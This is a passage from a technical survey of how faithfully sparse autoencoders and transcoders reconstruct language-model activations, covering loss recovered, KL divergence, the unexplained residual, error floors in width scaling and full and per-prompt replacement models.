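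The change in loss can be negative. *DLM-Scope* (2026) applies SAEs to LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. When SAEs replaced activations in shallow layers, the loss sometimes fell. The paper suggests that the SAE may improve the model's performance at its task. Loss recovered would score this departure from the original model above 100%.

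It is debatable whether an SAE should have to match every probability. Some of the differences that KL divergence counts may be noise among continuations that nobody wants to explain. KL divergence limits this problem by weighting each token by its original probability, so changes to tokens that were originally unlikely count for little.

Top-token agreement is the share of positions at which the original and spliced models rank the same token first. It is easy to understand, and it matters most when the model always outputs its most likely token. But it misses changes in probability that leave the top token the same. If the original model gives the top token a probability of 0.9 and the spliced model gives it 0.4, the two still agree if no other token overtakes it. The measure also exaggerates small changes when the top tokens are nearly tied. If two tokens with probabilities 0.31 and 0.30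 swap places, the position counts as a complete disagreement, although the KL divergence is only about 0.0003.

### Differences between sites and layers

He and colleagues found that splicing in reconstructions raised the loss more at attention outputs than at MLP outputs or in the residual stream, on both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. They measured the raw increase in loss rather than a ratio, so a smaller denominator cannot explain the difference. The result is surprising because an attention output is only one term in the residual stream.

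He et al. suggest, but did not test, that errors at attention outputs have larger effects later on because these outputs depend more on relations between tokens. They also found that at attention outputs, the SAEs with about 65,000 latents preserved the model's predictions less consistently than those with about 16,000 at the same L0.

The damage from splicing also varied with depth. In the residual stream and at MLP outputs, it was small in layers 0 and 1 and markedly larger in layers 2 to 4, then shrank gradually towards the end of the network. Because both sites showed this pattern, He and colleagues attribute it to a stage in the model's processing, perhaps one at which the model mixes features heavily. *DLM-Scope* found a different trend in LLaDA, where very sparse SAEs tended to do more damage in deeper layers.

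*Your SAE looks solved* estimated how many latents a TopK SAE needs at different depths. The log covers two models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, from Pythia, a family of open language models. The table gives the number of active latents per token at which splicing raises the loss 10% above its clean value, interpolated between the settings tested.

| Site in the residual stream | Pythia-70M | Pythia-410M |
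|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 62 | 107 |
| Middle layer | 117 | 188 |

These SAEs were trained on only 10 million tokens each. At the middle layer with 32 active latents, training on 100 million tokens instead cut the rise in loss from 27% to 10% of the clean loss for the smaller model, and from 29% to 8% for the larger one. The table is therefore better evidence of how briefly trained SAEs perform than of how hard each layer is to reconstruct. Published values for different layers and models are hard to compare unless the SAEs had similar training.

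### Dependence on the evaluation text

An SAE learns its dictionary from a model's activations on one body of text, and researchers often test it on other text from the same source. He et al., for example, trained and evaluated on separate parts of one collection of educational web pages. Such a test does not show how well the SAE would work on other kinds of text.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, tested this directly. They trained TopK SAEs on five models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, using three sources of text for each:

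- FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web pages
- The Pile, a broad mixture that includes academic papers and code
- text that the model itself generated when given only the marker that begins a sequence

They then spliced each SAE into its model and measured the rise in loss on all three sources and on two others, OpenWebText (web pages) and TinyStories (simple synthetic stories).

The SAEs trained on FineWeb raised the loss significantly more overall than the SAEs trained on the model's own text, and their results varied more from one test set to another. A researcher who had tested the FineWeb SAEs only on FineWeb would have missed this.

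Cho and colleagues had expected self-generated text to help because it stays within what the model has learned. However, the SAEs trained on The Pile were about as faithful as those trained on the model's own text, so the variety of the training text could explain the result as well as its source does. The comparison also used only one random seed per SAE. The generated text did not cover each model's full range, since less than a quarter of each model's vocabulary ever appeared as the first token.

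The score also depends on the text, because the clean and ablated losses vary with it. On the scale that divides by clean loss, a 0.3 rise in loss gives a score of 90% if the clean loss is 3.0, but 80% on easier text with a clean loss of 1.5. Reporting the raw rise alongside the score therefore helps when comparing results across texts.

Specialised tasks are a harder test. *Line of Sight* (2025) trained SAEs on a model that takes both images and text, mainly using image captions and simple instructions. Loss recovered on held-out data of the same kind, measured against a zero-ablation baseline, was fairly competitive with results for text-only models. The model was also tested on questions about images, many of them complex and multiple-choice. Its accuracy fell only slightly when SAE reconstructions replaced the activations at all image tokens. The paper gives the mismatch between captions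 and exam-style questions as a likely cause of the drop.

### Disagreements with reconstruction error

The same SAE often does best on both loss and reconstruction error. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) compares several designs on GPT-2 small. The design it proposes, which can use more latents for complex inputs, had the lowest normalised error and a smaller rise in loss on two bodies of text and at every dictionary size tested. Allowing more active latents also tends to improve both measures, so pooling results over many sparsity levels can make the two measures look interchangeable.

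They came apart in *Your SAE looks solved* when the number of active latents stayed fixed and the model grew. These are the results at the middle layer with 8 active latents:

| | Pythia-70M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error per token | 43.7 | 161.3 |
| Variance per token | 226.7 | 4,131.1 |
| Explained variance | 80.7% | 96.1% |
| Rise in loss, as a share of clean loss | 66% | 76.5% |

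The larger model's SAE has almost four times the squared error of the smaller model's. Its explained variance is higher, and nearly perfect, only because the variance in the denominator is 18 times as large.

The loss figures are less certain than the variance figures. Their confidence intervals overlap, although the larger model did worse at all six sparsity levels in the main experiment. With 32 active latents, the larger model did better after the longer training described above. With 8, longer training halved the smaller model's rise in loss, but the log contains no such result for the larger model, so it is unclear which would do better at that level.

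Squared error and loss recovered can also rank SAEs trained on the same model differently. *Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 with web text, comparing an ordinary TopK SAE with a Scale SAE, which divides its dictionary among many small subnetworks and uses a few of them for each input. On web text, the Scale SAE had the lowest squared error at every sparsity level. On biomedical exam questions, it still had the lowest error in nearly all settings, but the TopK SAE recovered slightly more loss at extreme sparsity, with at most 4 latents active. With 8 or more active, the Scale SAE recovered more.

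Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, report a larger disagreement. Much of the residual stream's content at one layer carries over from earlier layers, so ordinary SAEs at several layers relearn the same information. Poduval and colleagues took layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B and fitted a linear map from each to the next. They trained each later SAE only on what the map failed to predict. To reconstruct a later activation, they passed the earlier reconstruction through the map and added the SAE's output.

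Ordinary SAEs explained more variance than the new method at every sparsity level (82 to 90% against 78 to 86%). But when each SAE received activations from an unmodified run, the new method gave lower loss at every level. With 320 active latents per layer, replacing the activations at all four layers with reconstructions raised the loss from 2.260 to 2.398.

This comparison gives the new method an advantage that the sparsity level doesn't reflect. Overwriting the whole residual stream at layer 18 discards the effects of all earlier replacements, so the loss depends only on the reconstruction at layer 18. The ordinary reconstruction there uses 320 active latents, while the new method's reconstruction uses the latents of all four SAEs through the chain of maps.

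Poduval and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which each SAE received activations that earlier replacements had already altered. Ordinary SAEs did better with very few active latents, and the new method did better with 160 and 320. Which method is more faithful therefore depends on both the sparsity and how the test is run. End-to-end training, which targets the output directly, can make the two measures diverge even more.

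### What an average over tokens hides

Every score so far is an average over many tokens, and different patterns of damage can produce the same average. If splicing raises the loss by 0.5 on half the tokens and lowers it by 0.5 on the other half, the average rise is zero and loss recovered is 100%. KL divergence would detect this damage because it is never negative, so its values at different tokens cannot cancel out.

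Neither measure is sensitive to damage that is severe but rare. Suppose a behaviour of interest affects one token in 10,000, and splicing raises the loss on those tokens by 5, which divides the probability of the right token by about 150. The average loss then rises by 0.0005. With the zero-ablation baseline from the first example, loss recovered falls by less than 0.01 percentage points. A researcher studying such a behaviour has to measure fidelity on the texts where it occurs.

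Averages can also be imprecise. *Your SAE looks solved* used 200 passages of 256 tokens each for its evaluation. The smaller model's score of 0.34 with 8 active latents had a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.47. This interval reflects only uncertainty from the choice of passages, since only one SAE was trained per setting.

The few extreme activations that can dominate explained variance cause a separate problem, and Delisle and Tan measured how much error they can hide. In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, such activations place about 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. Let w be the share of variance along that direction. Then

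total FVU = w · (FVU along the direction) + (1 − w) · (FVU outside it)

The SAEs reconstructed the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term was close to zero, and the second term had almost no weight. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. In another set of SAEs for Qwen models, removing the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme norms almost eliminated the difference between the two figures.

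Delisle and Tan's remedy was to subtract the component along the dominant direction, train the SAE on the rest, and add the exact component back before splicing the reconstruction into the model. At the same number of active latents, this reduced the rise in loss by up to 44%, depending on the model. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the error outside the dominant direction fell by about a third, which would raise total explained variance only from 99.96% to about 99.98%.

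Part of the benefit comes from freeing latents for other uses. In three of the models, an ordinary SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents to partly rebuild the dominant direction on each extreme token. But most of the improvement came on ordinary tokens, which in GPT-2 accounted for about 84% of the reduction in error outside that direction.

Even measuring the loss at each token would not always show which reconstruction is at fault. Many other tokens attend to the ones with extreme activations, so a bad reconstruction at one of them can damage predictions throughout the text. Replacing activations with reconstructions at selected tokens helps to locate the cause. *Line of Sight* replaces activations at text tokens only, at image tokens only, and at all tokens, and reports the loss recovered for each.

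## The unexplained residual, or dark matter

Whatever an SAE fails to reconstruct is the residual:

e = x − x̂

The residual, also called dark matter, is the error vector used earlier with its sign reversed, so adding it to the reconstruction gives back the exact activation. Fidelity scores measure how large the residual is or how much harm leaving it out does, but not what it contains. If it consists of features that a larger dictionary would learn, more computing power will shrink it. If it contains something that no sparse dictionary represents well, explanations built from latents will keep leaving out that part of the model.

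### Three measurements with one name

Shi and colleagues point out that published figures for dark matter measure different things:

| What remains unexplained | Unit of measurement | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Activation variance | Squared distance | At most 35%, for SAEs on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Influence through error nodes, which carry the residual in a graph of the model's computation | Weighted paths from input to output | 39%, for an 18-layer model |
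| Prompts without a satisfying explanation | Prompts | About three quarters of those tried, for Claude 3.5 Haiku |

No formula converts one of these figures into another. Variance weights a direction by how much activations vary along it, while a graph weights it by its effect on later steps. The graph figure also depends on path length. If a tenth of the influence passed through error nodes at every step, 81% would avoid error nodes over a two-step path, but only 66% over a four-step path. The count of prompts depends on what the researchers found satisfying, and they can find an explanation unsatisfying for reasons unrelated to the residual. The rest of this discussion concerns activation variance.

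### Predicting the residual from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for structure in the residuals of open SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations, skipping the first 200 tokens of each text because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. On 150,000 of these activations they fitted two linear regressions, which they then tested on the rest:

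‖e‖² ≈ a · x + constant

e ≈ Bx + b

The regression with the vector a predicts only the size of the residual. The one with the matrix B predicts the whole vector.

The size of the residual was highly predictable. Engels and colleagues report an explained variance (R²) of 0.70 to 0.95, although their layer-by-layer results are weaker in the first few and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as token identity or activation norm, did much worse except in the first few layers.

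We would expect this if the residual were a sum of sparse features. If the features are perpendicular and each is either absent or present at a fixed strength, then each one present adds a fixed amount to the residual's squared length, so a weighted sum of the activation's entries can give the total exactly.

For the whole vector, R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72, with lower values for wider SAEs and for higher L0. A linear map can predict the residual when an SAE keeps omitting the same directions. In the earlier toy example, the SAE that always set the second entry to zero had the residual (0, x₂), which is an exact linear function of x.

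The paper summarises this result by saying that about half of the error vector is linearly predictable. But that figure is an average of the R² values for each entry of the vector, and Shi and colleagues caution that such an average need not equal the share of total error variance explained. Suppose one entry has a variance of 9 and an R² of 0.1, and another has a variance of 1 and an R² of 0.9. The average R² is 0.5, but the prediction accounts for only 1.8 of the total variance of 10, or 18%.

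### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues call the predicted part, Bx + b, the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error. Adding the linear error to the reconstruction leaves only the nonlinear error, whose share of the activation's variance is the nonlinear FVU.

At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear FVU hardly changed with dictionary size as long as L0 stayed about the same. Wider dictionaries reduced only the linear error. At the other layers examined, the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat with width, though fewer SAEs are available there.

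The same pattern held for individual tokens. For pairs of SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues multiplied the smaller SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant to predict the larger SAE's error on that token. The predictions were good, though less so for SAEs of very different sizes. Larger SAEs therefore have high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, and a researcher can use a smaller SAE to estimate which tokens a larger one will reconstruct poorly.

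To explain the split, Engels and colleagues model the residual as the sum of

- features that the SAE has not learned
- a dense part of the activation, which no small set of directions can represent
- errors that the SAE introduces by giving learned features slightly wrong directions or values

They suggest that the linear error is mostly unlearned features and dense structure, and that the nonlinear error is mostly introduced by the SAE.

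They tested this on artificial activations built from an SAE's own dictionary, so that the true features were known. Deleting latents imitated unlearned features, adding noise to the activations imitated the dense part, and adding noise to the reconstructions imitated the introduced part. The estimates correlated with the added noise at 0.98 for the dense part and 0.90 for the introduced part. When they built the activations from random directions instead, the method failed because the nonlinear share varied with the number of missing features even without any noise.

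Superposition may be one reason the regression fails. Linear maps recover overlapping features poorly, so part of an unlearned feature can end up in the nonlinear error even though the feature is an ordinary direction. The "nonlinear" error is therefore whatever this regression fails to predict, and it may still contain linear features.

Other experiments tested whether the two parts differ in kind. Across 329 SAEs, the size of the nonlinear error was harder to predict from the activation than the size of the linear error. Engels and colleagues also took one SAE whose residual had linear and nonlinear parts of about equal size, and trained a new SAE on each part. The FVU was 0.59 for the nonlinear error and 0.54 for the linear error, and the latents for the linear error scored about 5 percentage points higher on automated interpretability. These differences are in the predicted direction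 but small. The results are also weak evidence that the linear error consists mainly of sparse features, because the new SAE left more than half of it unexplained.

Both the linear and the nonlinear error affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added one of them back to the reconstruction before splicing it into the model, the loss recovered was roughly proportional to the size of the error added, with perhaps slightly more than expected for the linear error.

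The nonlinear error is also hard to remove. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary and the number of active latents fixed, but replaced the encoder with a slower search for better latent values. This reduced total FVU by 3 to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear FVU. If the SAE does introduce most of the nonlinear error, the dictionary is probably a bigger cause than the encoder's choice of values. The outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the model did somewhat better, predicting 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error.

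### The error floor in width scaling

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. Replacing those activations with the largest SAE's reconstructions, which leave out the residual, still raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with 10% of its compute, even though loss recovered against zero ablation was 98.2%.

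As the number of latents n grew, reconstruction error fell roughly as a power law, but the fit improved substantially when Gao and colleagues added a constant:

FVU ≈ A · n^(−α) + C

The power-law term shrinks towards zero as the dictionary widens, leaving C, the error floor. The fitted floor depends on the number of active latents k through C = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k), which gives 0.199 for k = 32 and 0.177 for k = 128.

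Engels and colleagues fitted the same form to SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with an L0 of about 60. The result is the curve behind the FVU of about 0.31 quoted earlier, which Shi and colleagues give as

FVU ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 · width^(−0.317)

| Width | Shrinking term | Constant | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.186 | 0.311 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.186 | 0.219 |

A dictionary 64 times as wide removes less than a third of the error. According to the formula, reducing the error to 0.20 would take about 16 million latents, and no width would reduce it to 0.18.

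That last prediction is an extrapolation. A power law without a constant, falling as width^(−0.084), passes through both FVU values in the table. At 131,072 latents, halfway between the two widths on a logarithmic scale, it gives 0.261, while the fitted curve gives 0.251. At a billion latents, it predicts an FVU of 0.12 instead of 0.19. Whether there appears to be a floor therefore depends on small differences within the measured range.

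Insufficient training could produce such differences. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, note that the training budgets of these open SAEs grew more slowly than their widths, leaving the widest furthest from convergence. If the widest SAEs perform worse than they could, the curve flattens too early. In a different setting, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fits a power law with no constant term to SAEs trained on vectors that each represent a whole text.

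Reconstruction error need not have a floor if width is unlimited. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent if it had a latent for every possible direction. Such a dictionary would explain nothing, but it shows that the fitted constant describes current SAEs at practical widths and is not a mathematical limit.

### What the residual may consist of

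The simplest explanation for the residual is that the SAE has not yet learned some rare features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites Anthropic's finding that a 34-million-latent SAE had latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet can list all of them.

Widening the dictionary may be an inefficient way to find the remaining features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models features that can each absorb many latents, such as those whose values lie along a curve. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and the error left after spending n latents on a feature is proportional to n^(−β). If β is smaller than α, the allocation that minimises total error keeps adding latents to common features, and the number of features found grows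 only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is the total number of latents. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, ten times as many latents find about four times as many features.

Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may also contain dense, unstructured noise. Shi and colleagues describe the control experiment behind this idea. SAEs trained on Gaussian noise had a width exponent of about −0.04, compared with −0.26 for GPT-2 small activations of the same dimension. At those rates, halving the error takes a dictionary about 14 times as wide for the activations and more than 30 million times as wide for the noise. The error from a noisy component would therefore look like a floor in any feasible experiment, even though it never stops falling. The control shows that noise could produce the observed bend in the curve, but not that the activations contain noise.

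Curved features could have a similar effect. An SAE with few active latents has to cover a curve with many short, nearly straight pieces, which fit worse where the curve bends sharply. Zaher and colleagues tested this on 150 artificial surfaces, varying dimension and curvature independently. Among surfaces of at least seven dimensions, how fast the error fell with width depended mainly on dimension, while curvature predicted the error at the largest width better than dimension did. SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly.

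Zaher and colleagues could fit a floor at only three layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. The layers with higher dimension and curvature had higher floors in both models, but three layers per model is little evidence. They also argue that curvature would leave some error even with unlimited latents. That seems too strong, since an unlimited dictionary could give every point on the surface its own latent. In their conclusion, however, they leave open whether the floor would persist at infinite width.

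Shrinkage explains little of the residual in recent SAEs. Engels and colleagues found that reconstructions from the open Gemma SAEs were about 10% shorter than the activations, but shortening an otherwise perfect reconstruction by 10% produces an error of only 1% of the activation's squared norm. A reconstruction that omits 19% of the squared norm and gets the rest exactly right is also 10% shorter, so the shortfall may not come from shrinkage. O'Neill and colleagues found that rescaling these SAEs' reconstructions would hardly improve them. If the linear error were only a correction for shrinkage, it would point along the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5.

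Dead latents, which never activate, make a dictionary narrower than its nominal size. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, and reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE. By the Gemma formula, losing 90% of about a million latents would raise FVU from 0.219 to 0.255, while losing 7% would raise it by less than 0.001. Dead latents could create a false floor in the error if their share grew with width, but they cause little of the error in well-trained SAEs.

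### A test with medical text

Training an SAE on a narrow subject tests whether rare features explain the linear error. For example, many medical features are rare in general text but common in medical text, so an SAE trained only on medical text should learn more of them with the same number of latents. If such features make up much of the linear error, that error should shrink.

O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens). The medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more variance than general-purpose SAEs of similar width and sparsity, and had higher loss recovered. On the 9B model, a linear map also predicted less of the medical SAEs' error, as we would expect if the predictable part comes from rare features.

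However, some of the medical SAEs' gain may come from learning the format of their training data, which consisted largely of uniformly formatted exam questions. Comparing them with SAEs trained on equally uniform text about another subject would help separate this effect from that of medical vocabulary.

The nonlinear FVU was higher for the medical SAEs than for the general ones. O'Neill and colleagues define nonlinear FVU as a share of the activation's variance, so the nonlinear remainder grew relative to the activation, although they describe it as smaller. Narrowing the subject therefore reduced the linear error but not the nonlinear error, which counts against their conclusion that an SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature a subject requires.

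## Running the model on its replacement parts alone

Most of the tests so far replace activations at one or a few sites and leave the rest of the model unchanged. A global replacement model has a transcoder in place of every MLP. At each layer, attention runs as usual on the activations it receives. The transcoder then reads the residual stream and adds its estimate of the MLP's output, and the next layer starts from the sum. The original MLPs never run, so nothing corrects a transcoder's errors.

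Running the model on its replacement parts alone directly tests sufficiency. If the replacement model predicts what the original predicts, then its latents, together with attention, are enough to produce the behaviour. A replacement model built for one prompt, with the missing amounts added back, matches the original by construction, so it cannot fail this test.

### Cross-layer transcoders

The simplest replacement model uses per-layer transcoders, each of which learns to imitate one MLP. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder instead. Let xₗ be the residual stream at layer l and yₗ the output of the MLP there. The latents fₗ and the reconstruction ŷₗ are

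fₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁ₗf₁ + D₂ₗf₂ + … + Dₗₗfₗ

Each layer has one encoder matrix, Eₗ, but its latents have a separate decoder matrix for every layer they write to. For example, D₂ₗ maps the latents of layer 2 to the MLP output of layer l. A per-layer transcoder has only the last term, Dₗₗfₗ.

All layers train together on one loss:

loss = Σ ‖yₗ − ŷₗ‖² + λ Σ tanh(s · ‖d‖ · f)

The first sum runs over layers and the second over every latent at every layer. In the second sum, f is the latent's activation, d is its decoder vectors joined end to end, and s is a constant. Tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a strongly active latent adds about λ to the penalty however strong it is. The penalty therefore approximates a count of active latents and does little to shrink strong activations.

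Models often amplify the same information over several layers in a row, and one cross-layer latent can represent all of those steps. This shortens explanations, but it also lets the transcoder learn shortcuts that the original model does not take.

Cross-layer transcoders are also very large. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained one on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers and activations with 4,096 entries. The transcoder has 32,768 latents per layer and needs 666 decoder matrices, where per-layer transcoders would need 36. Those matrices hold about 89 billion numbers, more than ten times as many as the model. For Gemma 2 9B, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million latents would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a data-centre processor.

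The middle of the network is the hardest part to imitate. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer 10 active latents, FVU was about 5 to 12% in the first few layers, above 40% in layers 15 to 19 and below 4% in the last layer. Sharing a budget of 360 latents across all the layers moved some of them from the last layers to the middle, but lowered average FVU only from 27.6% to 27.1%. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a 12-layer image classifier, where explained variance was at least 96% in the first and last layers and about 86% in layers 7 to 9.

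Enlarging the dictionary reduces error slowly. In Zhuo and colleagues' experiments, doubling the number of latents lowered FVU by about 11%. If that rate held beyond the sizes they tested, halving FVU would take about 76 times as many latents.

### How errors compound

In an uncorrected run, each layer passes its errors on to the next. Suppose that all 18 layers of a model have a replaced MLP, that each replacement adds an error 5% as long as the residual stream, and that the stream's length stays constant. The total error at the end depends on two further assumptions. One is whether the errors of different layers point in unrelated (perpendicular) directions or in the same direction. The other is the factor g by which each layer multiplies the error it receives. The final error, relative to the length of the stream, is

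0.05 · √(1 + g² + g⁴ + … + g³⁴) for unrelated directions

0.05 · (1 + g + g² + … + g¹⁷) for the same direction

| Effect of each layer on incoming error | Unrelated directions | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks it by 10% (g = 0.9) | 11% | 42% |
| Leaves it unchanged (g = 1) | 21% | 90% |
| Enlarges it by 10% (g = 1.1) | 60% | 228% |

The same 5% error can be harmless or ruinous, depending on what the original model's layers do to errors. Measuring each transcoder separately does not show which it will be.

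The assumption that every layer adds the same 5% is also optimistic. The transcoders were trained on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model they receive activations that earlier replacements have changed. Ameisen and colleagues call these inputs "off-distribution". A small change can have a large effect because JumpReLU latents switch off abruptly. If a latent has a threshold of 1, an input of 1.05 gives an activation of 1.05, but an input of 0.98 gives 0. Altered activations can also make a token attend to the wrong place and pick up errors from other tokens.

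This may affect cross-layer transcoders less than per-layer ones, because the early latents of a cross-layer transcoder read activations that few replacements have altered and write directly to the outputs of much later layers.

### Agreement with the original model

Ameisen and colleagues measured how often a replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's. For a small 18-layer language model, the replacement using the largest cross-layer transcoder, which had 10 million latents, matched on 50% of the test prompts. Agreement rose with dictionary size and was lower for per-layer transcoders.

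They drew the prompts at random from those whose next token the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The confidence limit removes easy tokens, which would have raised the score. Because the original model's top token is always the true one, the 50% match rate is also the replacement model's accuracy on these prompts. Some of those matches may be weak evidence of faithfulness, because an unrelated language model would also predict many of these tokens.

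The same transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 active latents per token. If this is a ratio of squared lengths, as is usual, the typical error is about a third as long as the MLP output. That error would be 5% as long as the residual stream, as in the example above, if MLP outputs were about 15% as long as the stream. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, a transcoder with 30 million latents had an error of 21.7% with 235 active. The 50% agreement was measured on the small model and doesn't imply that Haiku's replacement would do as well.

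The literature on language models has not replaced this figure. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still gives about 50% for a full replacement. Other work measures KL divergence from the original model. In the five-organisation report *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all of GPT-2's MLPs with per-layer transcoders that had an extra linear path from input to output. The KL divergence was 0.33. They then trained the transcoders further on a mixture of KL divergence and reconstruction error, which cut the divergence to 0.20 and left the average FVU almost unchanged, at 0.23.

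However, the share of influence on the output that Lindsey and colleagues could trace through latents, rather than through unexplained residuals, fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. The replacement model imitated the original more closely but did not explain it better, and they did not pursue the method. They suggest that giving reconstruction error more weight might have changed the result.

Pruned neurons show a similar split in Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison with transcoders, and the neurons' advantage in KL divergence held on several models. Adding a second linear path, directly from the MLP's input, improved the neurons' FVU but not their KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. But only the neurons' correction was trained on KL divergence, and the GPT-2 experiment shows that such training can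 reduce a transcoder's KL divergence by more than a third.

Image generators may tolerate replacement better, or may only appear to. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs of the image model FLUX.1[schnell] with transcoders and compared the resulting model's output with the original's on 512 prompts. In the published examples, the replacement model kept the composition, object placement and style, but textures, small objects and sharp edges differed. The paper concludes that its transcoders are faithful enough for tracing circuits. Similar images are weak evidence for that, since they don't show that the two models compute them in the same way.

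### Replacing attention as well

All of these models still use the original attention layers, which leaves part of the computation unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. Their method traces Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer back to latents that fire after "(B)", but it does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the attention layers compute that step.

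*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Lorsa, a sparse substitute for an attention layer. It consists of thousands of small attention heads, only a few of which are active at a time, and each head writes along a single direction. According to *Llamascopium*, the page for OpenMOSS's software library, the team combined Lorsas and transcoders in February 2026 into what it calls Complete Replacement Models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs from one of these models, built for Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs also show which pairs of latents make a head attend from one token to another.

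Replacing attention as well doubles the number of places where errors enter. If the errors are unrelated and later layers leave them unchanged, as in the simplest case above, going from 18 replacements to 36 would raise the final error from 21% to 30%.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that, for both kinds of replacement in a chess model, the average error length was below 30% of the average output length in every replaced layer, and explained variance was above 60%. The second bound is much weaker than the first would imply, since an error of 30% in length is only 9% in squared length. The two are compatible if the outputs have a large mean, which explained variance leaves out. Both figures describe layers one at a time, so they do not show how well the chess model would play with every layer replaced.

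### Weights that hold across inputs

A graph for a single prompt is what Lindsey and colleagues call an execution trace. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. A global replacement model also has the fixed weights between latents described earlier, which do not depend on the prompt. For a cross-layer transcoder, the direct weight from latent s to a latent t in a later layer is

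V = (sum of s's decoder vectors for all layers before t's) · (encoder vector of t)

These weights can support general claims. Ameisen and colleagues found that latents promoting numbers that end in 5 receive input from latents for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". Dunefsky and colleagues used a similar product to measure how strongly each token in GPT-2 small's vocabulary would directly activate one latent in the first layer. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so they could identify the latent as one for mostly Polish surnames without looking at any text on which it fired.

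Most global weights are much harder to read, because millions of latents share a residual stream with only thousands of dimensions. Two random directions in 2,500 dimensions have a cosine similarity of around 0.02 in magnitude. Among a million random directions, about 60 would have a similarity above 0.08 in magnitude with any given direction. A latent can therefore have strong weights to many others that never fire on the same text, and those weights have no effect. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. They found that many of the largest weights of a latent that promotes the names of games led to latents with no clear connection to games.

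One remedy is to multiply each weight by the source's average activation, giving more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

adjusted weight = V · (average of source × target) / (average of target)

With this adjustment, a source with a weight of 2 scores 0 if it never fires with the target. A source with a weight of 0.5 scores 1.5 if its weighted average activation is 3. In the games example, the adjustment removed many unrelated latents and kept the sensible ones.

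But the adjusted weights depend on the text used to compute the averages, so they no longer hold for every input. They also miss inhibition. If one latent reliably switches another off, the two never fire together, and the adjusted weight is zero however important the connection is. Ameisen and colleagues also found that some extremely small weights became large after the adjustment, which suggests the adjustment does more than remove interference. Neither the adjusted nor the unadjusted weights include effects that travel through attention.

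Restricting the analysis to a narrow task works better. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the latents that were active on at least 10 of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense as steps in addition, but the resulting claims hold only for addition.

Even perfectly readable global weights would describe the replacement model, not the original. The replacement fails to reproduce half of the original's correct but uncertain predictions, so a rule that holds for the replacement on every input may be false of the original on many of them. Researchers therefore have to test each rule separately on the original model. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues based most of their explanations on single prompts, for which they could restore what the transcoder had missed.

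## Adding the error back: local replacement models and error nodes

Ameisen and colleagues base most of their explanations on local replacement models, each built for a single prompt. A local replacement model reproduces the original model's output on its prompt because it adds back, as constants, whatever the transcoders missed.

### Building the model for one prompt

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record every MLP output y, the attention patterns (how much each token takes from each earlier token) and the normalisation denominators (the numbers by which layers rescale the residual stream).
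2. Run the transcoders on the recorded residual stream to get the reconstructions ŷ, and compute the error e = y − ŷ at every layer and token.
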